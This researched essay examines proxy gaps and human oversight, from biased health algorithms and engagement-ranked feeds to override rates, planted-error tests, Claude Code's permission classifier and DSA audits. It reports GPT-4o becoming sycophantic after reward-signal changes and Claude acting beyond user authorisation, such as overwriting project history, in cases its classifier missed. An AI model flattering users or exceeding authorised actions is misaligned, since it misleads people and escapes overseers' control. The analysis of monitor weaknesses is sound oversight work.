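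The repair was quick to design once someone had found the fault, but finding it took years. The patient data came from 2013 to 2015, so the gap had existed for nearly four years, at least, when the paper appeared in October 2019. Researchers had known for two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a plan to include the improvements in a future release but give no date.

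Regulators acted only after publication. Government Technology quotes a letter of 25 October 2019 in which New York officials told UnitedHealth Group to show that its algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company defended the product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

### Facebook repairs a proxy

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking began as an attempt to close a gap. The company had been ranking posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In January it announced that it would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* (2018) as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation.

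Facebook had some evidence about users' welfare as well as their clicks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the company had closely studied which kinds of posts stressed or harmed users, according to a summary of The New York Times' *Facebook Overhauls News Feed to Focus on What Friends and Family Share* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the News Feed changes reduced time on Facebook by roughly 5%. A firm can therefore accept a fall in a profitable proxy, such as time spent on its site, when it believes the proxy no longer tracks what it wants, although Zuckerberg also expected the change to make Facebook more successful in the long run.

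But the replacement was another proxy. Mosseri explained in announcing the update that, to rank a post, Facebook had to predict whether a user would want to interact with friends about it. A bitter argument under a news story generates plenty of interaction. Zuckerberg said he expected the amount of interaction to rise over time, but a rise wouldn't show that the interactions meant anything to the people having them.

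Journalists later reported, from leaked company documents, that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded angry posts. If so, Facebook had evidence that its fix had created a new gap, and the public learned of it through a leak.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed Facebook and Twitter posts from the years before the 2020 US election and linked higher engagement to posts about political opponents. As outsiders, the researchers lacked the data to tell which users were engaging, and they couldn't tell how much the companies' algorithms contributed. Their results are consistent with the leaked warnings but don't show what the 2018 change did. None of this evidence measures Facebook's gap or establishes how long the company took to correct it.

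### What Twitter's users said they wanted

A platform needs some proxy to rank posts. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a broad goal, such as keeping users entertained, doesn't determine which of two posts to show someone next. A platform can rank posts by engagement because software can predict it for each post. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

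*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this ranking without the company's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They then showed users both sets in random order and asked, among other questions, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

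Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any system, so comparing the ranked feed with the chronological list of tweets from accounts they follow helps to isolate what the ranking adds.

Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across the whole feed, the algorithm's choices contained more hostility towards political opponents and left readers feeling worse about them.

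Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform. So the proxy rose, while users' ratings of political tweets fell below what they would have been without ranking. In the laboratory experiments, that would correspond to optimising past the point where the entire gain is lost. For tweets in general, users still seemed to benefit slightly from optimising the proxy.

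These effects are small and come from one 17-day period. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated every tweet, which people don't normally stop to do. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they analysed only the first five tweets in each feed, and when they used GPT-4 instead of the users to rate features such as anger.

### Engagement and users' values

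Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later measured the goal differently in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by asking whether X promoted posts that expressed its users' values. They collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024 and had a language model label the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. They worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed, and compared the order of those values with each user's own priorities.

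They measured the match as a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's selection from those posts had a correlation of −0.15, so it tended to favour values that the user ranked lower.

The average combines different results for Democrats (−0.23) and Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The misalignment therefore looks well supported for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

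Participants thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did. When Epstein and colleagues asked which values it promoted, the values both groups described correlated slightly with their own (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats). A survey asking users whether their feed reflected their values would have missed much of the gap.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies contribute to the gap. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. For Democrats, the correlation was −0.07 for replies and 0.41 for reposts. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action counted the same as a like, replies at that weight would supply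 about two-thirds of the total score. A user who argues with posts they dislike could then see more of them and reply to those too.

This explanation has not yet been tested directly. The data on individual engagement came from only 149 people and 961 actions over 24 hours, and nobody changed the weight on replies to see what would happen. If the explanation is right, there is also reason to worry about Facebook's repair, which favoured posts that started conversations.

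### Do clicks show what people really want?

Economists often trust what people do over what they say. On this view, people who spend more time with a ranked feed prefer it, and their survey answers reflect how they would like to see themselves. The apparent gap would then be a fault in the survey.

Milli and colleagues tested what would happen if each user's feed contained the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the user had rated highest. Hostility fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People sometimes give the answers they think researchers want to hear, but participants who were trying to look good would presumably have given low ratings to hostile tweets of every kind. The result therefore makes it more likely that they were answering honestly.

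Users' actions also give conflicting evidence of what they value. Epstein and colleagues found that following accounts and liking posts fitted users' values much better than replying did. A platform that claims to follow its users' behaviour therefore still has to decide how much each action counts.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey ratings in ranking can improve retention. If so, the ratings help predict whether users will come back, beyond what immediate engagement can predict. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which moving hostile posts further down Twitter feeds didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Some of the content that users dislike may therefore add little to engagement.

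Clicks are useful but probably not conclusive evidence of what people want, and survey answers are a proxy too. The feed built from users' ratings showed them fewer political posts from the other side, which could reinforce what they already believed. A feed might give people what they ask for and still be bad for public debate, so the size of the gap depends on whether the goal is satisfied users or a well-informed public.

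A gap in users' ratings also doesn't establish lasting harm. Milli and colleagues note that an experiment with the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political hostility over up to three months. That experiment couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm rewards.

### A test that shared the proxy's fault

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Although OpenAI had several ways to evaluate the model before release, the updated version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy.

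OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison criticised that account as thin, but welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May (Willison, 2025). This second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

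A thumbs-down often means an answer was bad, so the signal was useful, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of fresh data and of the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company has the training data to check it.

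Before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, where OpenAI runs a model on prepared questions. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare a small group given the new version with everyone else. However, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

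The company had encouraging numbers, but a few people were uneasy about the update. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared to be. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to raise the same kind of rating, and users' preferences between pairs probably favour agreeable answers for the same reasons that ratings do. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well on both. The tests could confirm that the proxy had risen, but they weren't an independent measure of whether the answers had improved. The testers' impressions were closer to an independent measure because OpenAI hadn't trained the model on them.

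OpenAI corrected the update quickly once it was public. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The update was fully withdrawn roughly five days after its release began. Testers had noticed something before launch, so the interval from the first internal sign was longer, but OpenAI doesn't say when they noticed it.

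This case meets the first two requirements for steering but not the third. A single company controlled the model, still had the old version and could replace it for everyone at once. The company also promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when A/B tests look good.

### Who could have seen the gap?

In the health, Twitter and GPT-4o cases, the operators could not have seen the problem from the figures they relied on. The health algorithm predicted costs accurately, Twitter's users spent more time on the site, and ChatGPT's users liked the new model. Detecting the problem required a second measure. The same is probably true of Facebook, but the evidence for that case is mostly second-hand.

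Access to that measure varied widely. Obermeyer and colleagues needed an algorithm's scores, the quantity it predicted and the health records of the same patients. They describe having all three as a rare opportunity, since companies usually keep such algorithms secret. Other health systems that used the software had their own scores and records and could in principle have made the same comparison. Patients and regulators couldn't have made it without the health systems' cooperation.

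Feeds are easier to study from outside because users can agree to share what they see. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi recruited volunteers for *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), which was published before the study by Milli and colleagues. They found, for example, that Twitter's algorithm boosted messages from far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them, though the margin of error ran from 5% to 43%. Such an audit shows what a feed promotes, but to find a proxy gap, researchers also have to ask users what they want, as Milli and colleagues did.

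Outsiders could test the new GPT-4o only after its release, but they needed no special data to do so. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could describe a bad plan and see whether the model praised it, which helps explain why the error was short-lived. By contrast, people using the health algorithm's results saw only individual patients, and they could not tell from any single case that some patients were sicker than others with the same score.

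Data can expose a gap only if somebody has said what the system is for. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, measuring bias starts with describing what an ideal algorithm would output and then comparing the real one with it. Describing the ideal was fairly easy for the health algorithm, because the programme existed to help the sick. It is much harder for a social media feed, because its owner, its users and the wider public may want different things from it.

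None of these studies followed a gap over several years, so they can show that one existed but not that it was widening. The two Twitter studies come closest, with data from February 2023 and autumn 2024, but they don't establish a trend because one used questions about individual tweets and the other used questions about general values. The company's algorithm may also have changed in between. A useful series would come from asking a new random sample of users the same question every year and publishing the answers beside the engagement figures. Many platforms already use survey ratings of individual posts in their rankings, so they may have years of data, though only ratings kept out of the ranking would count as independent.

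## What does a falling rate of human override show?

A falling override rate can mean that a system has improved or that its reviewers have stopped checking. Researchers can tell which by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the largest recent test of this kind, people caught about one planted error in seven.

### Why the rate alone is ambiguous

Three quantities determine the override rate:

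override rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Here, e is the system's error rate, h is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject by mistake. Of all outputs, e·h is the share that are wrong and rejected, and the rest of the formula is the share that are correct but rejected.

Very different offices can have the same override rate:

| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
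| System's error rate (e) | 3% | 20% |
| Catch rate (h) | 100% | 10% |
| Correct outputs rejected (f) | 0% | 1.25% |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs | 0 | 180 |

Suppose the override rate then falls to 1% in both offices. In the careful office, the system's error rate may have dropped to 1%, with reviewers still catching every error. In the careless office, the system may make as many errors as before while reviewers no longer catch any, and the 1% of outputs they override may all be correct ones rejected by mistake. A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell which office was which.

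A planted error measures h directly, because whoever planted it knows that the output is wrong. Airport security services use this method when they insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If managers also mix in outputs they know to be correct, they can measure f, and then work out how often the system itself is wrong:

e = (override rate − f) / (h − f)

For the careless office, that gives (3 − 1.25)/(10 − 1.25), or 20%. The estimate becomes unreliable as h approaches f. If reviewers reject good and bad outputs equally often, their decisions contain no information about the system's errors.

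The override rate also limits the catch rate, h. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so h can be no more than the override rate divided by the error rate, e. If e is more than twice the override rate, reviewers must be missing most of the system's errors, and even a rough independent estimate of e can be enough to show this.

Planted errors have weaknesses too. They have to resemble the mistakes the system makes, and people can only plant mistakes they have thought of. Reviewers who expect planted errors may be more alert than usual. Somebody also has to remove each planted error before it does harm.

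### What programmers approve

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the work plans the program presented.

The contrast might mean that people read plans but approve commands without reading them. It might also mean that plans are wrong more often than routine commands, since a plan is a guess about what the user wants. In the formula, a higher e would explain the difference just as well as a higher h. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe.

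Its experiment provides stronger evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

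If ordinary users also catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, a 3% override rate is compatible with an error rate from zero to 22%. If they catch only 5%, the upper limit rises to 60%. That figure is implausibly high for Claude Code, but the less carefully people check commands, the weaker their approval is as evidence that the commands are safe.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, and it reports that business customers who use the classifier submit about 25% more proposed code changes. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who rejected every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

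The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Testers knew they were being evaluated, although not for what, which may have made them more careful. But the projects weren't their own, and they had little to lose if something broke. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but careless testers may also have clicked faster and so reached more requests. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real use for approval to be a dependable check.

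The published approval rate has also risen. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93%, so the override rate fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands by the later date, or users may have grown less attentive. The mix of users also changed as the product grew, and Anthropic may have calculated the two figures differently. A planted-error test, run at both dates, could have explained the decline.

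Some of the decline in oversight doesn't show up in the override rate. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. A command that nobody reviews is neither approved nor rejected, so it isn't counted in the override rate. The rate could stay at 3% while the share of commands that people review falls towards zero. Anyone who records the override rate therefore also needs to record the share of outputs that people review.

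### Trust that users may have earned

People who stop approving every step may still be supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does between one instruction and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

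Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking each action in advance to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions would probably increase even if users paid no more attention than before, because users who no longer approve commands in advance can stop a bad one only by interrupting. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or correcting Claude, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

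A falling override rate is stronger evidence of earned trust if results also improve. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A healthy decline in overrides should look like this, provided that somebody measures success independently of how rarely people intervene.

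Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern across about 400,000 sessions, with experts delegating more than novices. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and each instruction from an expert led to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, only 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users of intermediate skill or better.

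This only partly supports the benign explanation. Claude rated users' expertise from transcripts, partly by whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them, so it would tend to rate attentive users as experts. A task can also succeed even if something dangerous happened along the way. And people seem to supervise harder work less. On its service for outside developers, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Checking every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

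### Doctors and a failing AI

A programmer who approves a bad command may just want to get on with the job. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested people whose only task was to get the answer right. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its advice so that it was right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and wrong every time for the last ten.

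Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This was meant to stop them relying on the AI, but it didn't help. In the last block, they were right only 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for participants who saw it from the start. The first group's accuracy before seeing the advice stayed about the same throughout the experiment, so the recordings weren't getting much harder. Some of them had evidently reached the correct answer by themselves and then given it up.

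Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors' confidence in their own first answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI. This would be a form of automation bias that simply asking people to think for themselves can't fix.

Anyone tracking the override rate would still have had a warning. Participants would have scored 90% in the first block if they had accepted all the advice. They scored 81%, so they must have rejected correct advice in at least 9% of cases, and their override rate was at most 29%. In the last block all the advice was wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the rate was 58%. It had at least doubled, although few participants noticed a problem. A hospital that tracked disagreements between its doctors and its AI might therefore spot a failure that the doctors miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,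 proposes monitoring these disagreements and periodically testing how well doctors perform without the AI.

The warning might be weaker in practice. An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, and slow deterioration would be harder to see. In the last block the researchers also paired each recording with another recording's picture, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from the bad advice. The participants worked without patients, clinical notes or the pressures of a ward. More than a third of them were students, although accounting for experience didn't change the result.

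Other experiments make it less likely that these doctors were unusually trusting. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice that half the doctors received. This group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so training in how AI can fail didn't fully protect them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians better evidence by letting them treat a series of fictitious patients and see the results. These contradicted the AI's claim that some patients were more sensitive to the treatment than others, but the physicians still struggled to learn from the results.

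### Can reviewers lose the skill to object?

A reviewer who wants to catch errors also needs the ability to recognise them. If people lose that ability because software does the work, they catch a smaller share of errors however hard they try, and switching the system off becomes harder.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four centres in Poland where doctors began using software that highlights suspicious growths in the bowel during an examination. The study compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

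The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something besides the AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is one possible cause. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived and may have paid less attention to each one.

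A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
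| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Polish decline, about 27% when measured as odds, lies just outside the Norwegian study's margins of error. Pedersen and colleagues' margins allow for a decline of up to 21% among less experienced doctors and 24% among experienced ones. However, the comparison is rough because the Norwegian researchers counted polyps by size and the Polish researchers counted precancerous growths. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies suggest that a rapid loss of skill is possible but not typical. Neither shows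 what happens to doctors who use such software for ten years, or who train with it from the beginning.

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out to Rosenbluth that many old skills become obsolete harmlessly when a new technology replaces them. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replied that AI is different because people need to supervise it over the long term, since a system trained on past data can get worse as the world changes. A doctor who can no longer find growths without the software is less able to notice when it starts to miss them.

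### Override rates in public institutions

Few institutions publish their override rates. Spain's police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a person who has reported violence by a partner will suffer more of it. Officers fill in a questionnaire, the software assigns a level of risk, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation reported in its external audit (2022) that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

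A 5% override rate could be reasonable if the software is usually right. Counting how many people in the low-risk group were attacked again is not enough to check this, because the risk level also affects how well the police protect them. A person rated high-risk may be safe only because officers acted on the score. A better test would be to give officers past cases in which the software seriously underestimated the danger and see how often they raise the level.

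Poland's figure is so low that it is informative even without such a test. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. If the software put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, staff corrected at most 12% of the mistakes. Good results alone could explain so few changes only if a short questionnaire sorted people with more than 99% accuracy, which is hard to believe. Niklas has described more ordinary reasons, including that staff lacked time to consider each case and feared criticism from their supervisors.

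Managers can also deliberately lower the override rate. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. If so, a low override rate at naviHealth would mostly reflect obedience to those targets and could not show whether staff agreed with the predictions.

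Patients and their families made similar allegations in court. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, appeals would reverse only about two in every 1,000 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is not an estimate of how often the denials were wrong overall. But if the figures are correct, they show that a system's decisions can be overridden very rarely even when most of those reviewed are wrong. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, including breach of contract, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

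At naviHealth and in the Polish job centres, a person still checked the software's output before it became a decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed even that check.

### When fewer overrides are better

Overriding a system improves decisions only if the people who do it are right more often than the system in those cases. Often they aren't, so a low override rate isn't necessarily a loss.

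*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better. In a court like this, a falling override rate would probably mean better decisions, unless the skilled judges were the ones who stopped overriding.

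Schlicker and colleagues found something similar in their first block, where participants who could have scored 90% by following the AI scored 81%. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the possibility that doctors will increasingly hold back AI systems that outperform them. This is the problem of f in the formula. When a system makes few errors, most of the outputs reviewers could change are already correct. If a system is right 99% of the time, reviewers who catch half its errors but reject 1% of its correct outputs do more harm than good.

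Bail studies are limited because they score judges on outcomes such as missed court dates, which are much the same as what the algorithm predicts. A judge may also consider whether a defendant, if detained, would lose a job or leave a child without a carer. An override made for these reasons looks like a mistake by the algorithm's measure, even though it may serve the goal better. If the measure is a flawed proxy, acting on the finding that people should override less could widen the proxy gap.

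People can also be good at noticing when a system is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answered calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. Software gave each case a risk score, but a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores, so the fault worked like a large test with deliberately planted errors. Workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

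The call workers had an advantage over the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. They had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, while the software worked from administrative records. The doctors had little information beyond the recording that the AI was also supposed to have assessed. This may explain much of the difference, although the studies also differed in the kind of work and in how badly the system failed. The comparison suggests that an override rate is more informative where reviewers have their own information, and enough time and authority to act on it.

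### Handing the review to software

If people catch so little, a company may reasonably let software do the checking. Anthropic's classifier caught 800 dangerous commands that testers approved. Testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%, a lower rate than they managed on the commands it caught. Had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89% for the classifier alone, so adding a tired human to a good classifier provides little extra protection.

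Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions where people approved the commands, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier approved them. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people who chose the classifier may have been doing different work.

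The classifier also misses some unauthorised actions. In tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised, an earlier version let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic described the classifier as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every command, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, attacked a later version with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

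When a classifier reviews commands instead of a person, the share it blocks follows the same formula as the human override rate, but with the classifier's catch rate and false alarms. A falling block rate is just as ambiguous, and planted errors can resolve the ambiguity in the same way. They are easier to use with a classifier, because human reviewers can get bored or guess that they are being tested after a long run of harmless commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

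A high catch rate for the classifier doesn't show that people can still correct the system. Anthropic trains both Claude and the classifier that checks it, and if the two share a blind spot, the errors Anthropic plants to test the classifier may not cover it. Outside testers such as Apollo reduce this risk. Users also get less practice at judging commands. Claude Code goes back to asking for permission after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People then have to take over in the sessions that have gone most wrong, possibly after hours without reviewing anything, and Anthropic's experiment didn't measure how many dangerous commands they would catch at that point.

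## What do failed or impossible audits show?

A failed audit may mean only that the auditor found a fault, which shows that people can still examine the system. If an audit ends without an opinion, or a system behaves differently because someone is testing it, that is a stronger sign that people can no longer check the system. Often nobody audits the system at all, and the lack of findings then shows very little.

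People call all four outcomes audit failures, but each has its own meaning and its own innocent explanation:

| Outcome | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds a fault | Someone looked and could see | The fault may be minor or easy to repair |
| The auditor reaches no opinion | Evidence is missing, or nobody can interpret it | The auditor may be avoiding a legal risk |
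| Nobody carries out an audit | Very little either way | The system may be harmless or outside the law |
| The system behaves differently in a test | Test results no longer describe ordinary use | The test may be too artificial to compare with ordinary use |

### Faults that auditors could see

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes a fairly healthy kind of failure. The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. It then examined nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. Some did supporting jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others partly automated decisions, such as those on housing benefit.

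Six of the nine algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) failed. The Court picked the nine through a risk analysis, so their failure rate can't be applied to Dutch government algorithms in general. Failing a basic requirement, such as data security, also doesn't show that an algorithm is pursuing a bad proxy. But the Court could examine both simple and complex algorithms closely enough to say what was wrong, which fits the conclusion of its earlier report, *Understanding algorithms*, that an algorithm does not have to be a black box.

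People could also still switch these systems off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. The Court warned that stopping it also carried risks, because staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Audits that end without an opinion

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has produced much more data on what auditors can't establish. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, or issues a disclaimer if there isn't enough evidence for one.

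Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, tabulated the conclusions of the first 19 reports, published in late 2024. They add up to 1,305 conclusions on obligations that applied to a service, and 110 of those (8.4%) contain no opinion. Nine services account for all 110, including these:

| Service | Obligations that applied | No opinion because of an investigation | No opinion for lack of evidence | Share without an opinion |
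|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 80 | 0 | 30 | 38% |
| AliExpress | 78 | 19 | 0 | 24% |
| Facebook | 66 | 14 | 0 | 21% |
| Instagram | 68 | 14 | 0 | 21% |
| Zalando | 87 | 0 | 18 | 21% |
| TikTok | 70 | 6 | 0 | 9% |
| LinkedIn | 69 | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| All 19 services | 1,305 | 53 | 57 | 8% |

Auditors withheld an opinion for two reasons, which have very different implications. In 53 cases, the reason was that the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, was already investigating the service. Facebook's auditor, the accounting firm EY, argued that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, replies that the law doesn't let auditors skip an obligation for this reason, and that EY itself said Facebook had cooperated fully.

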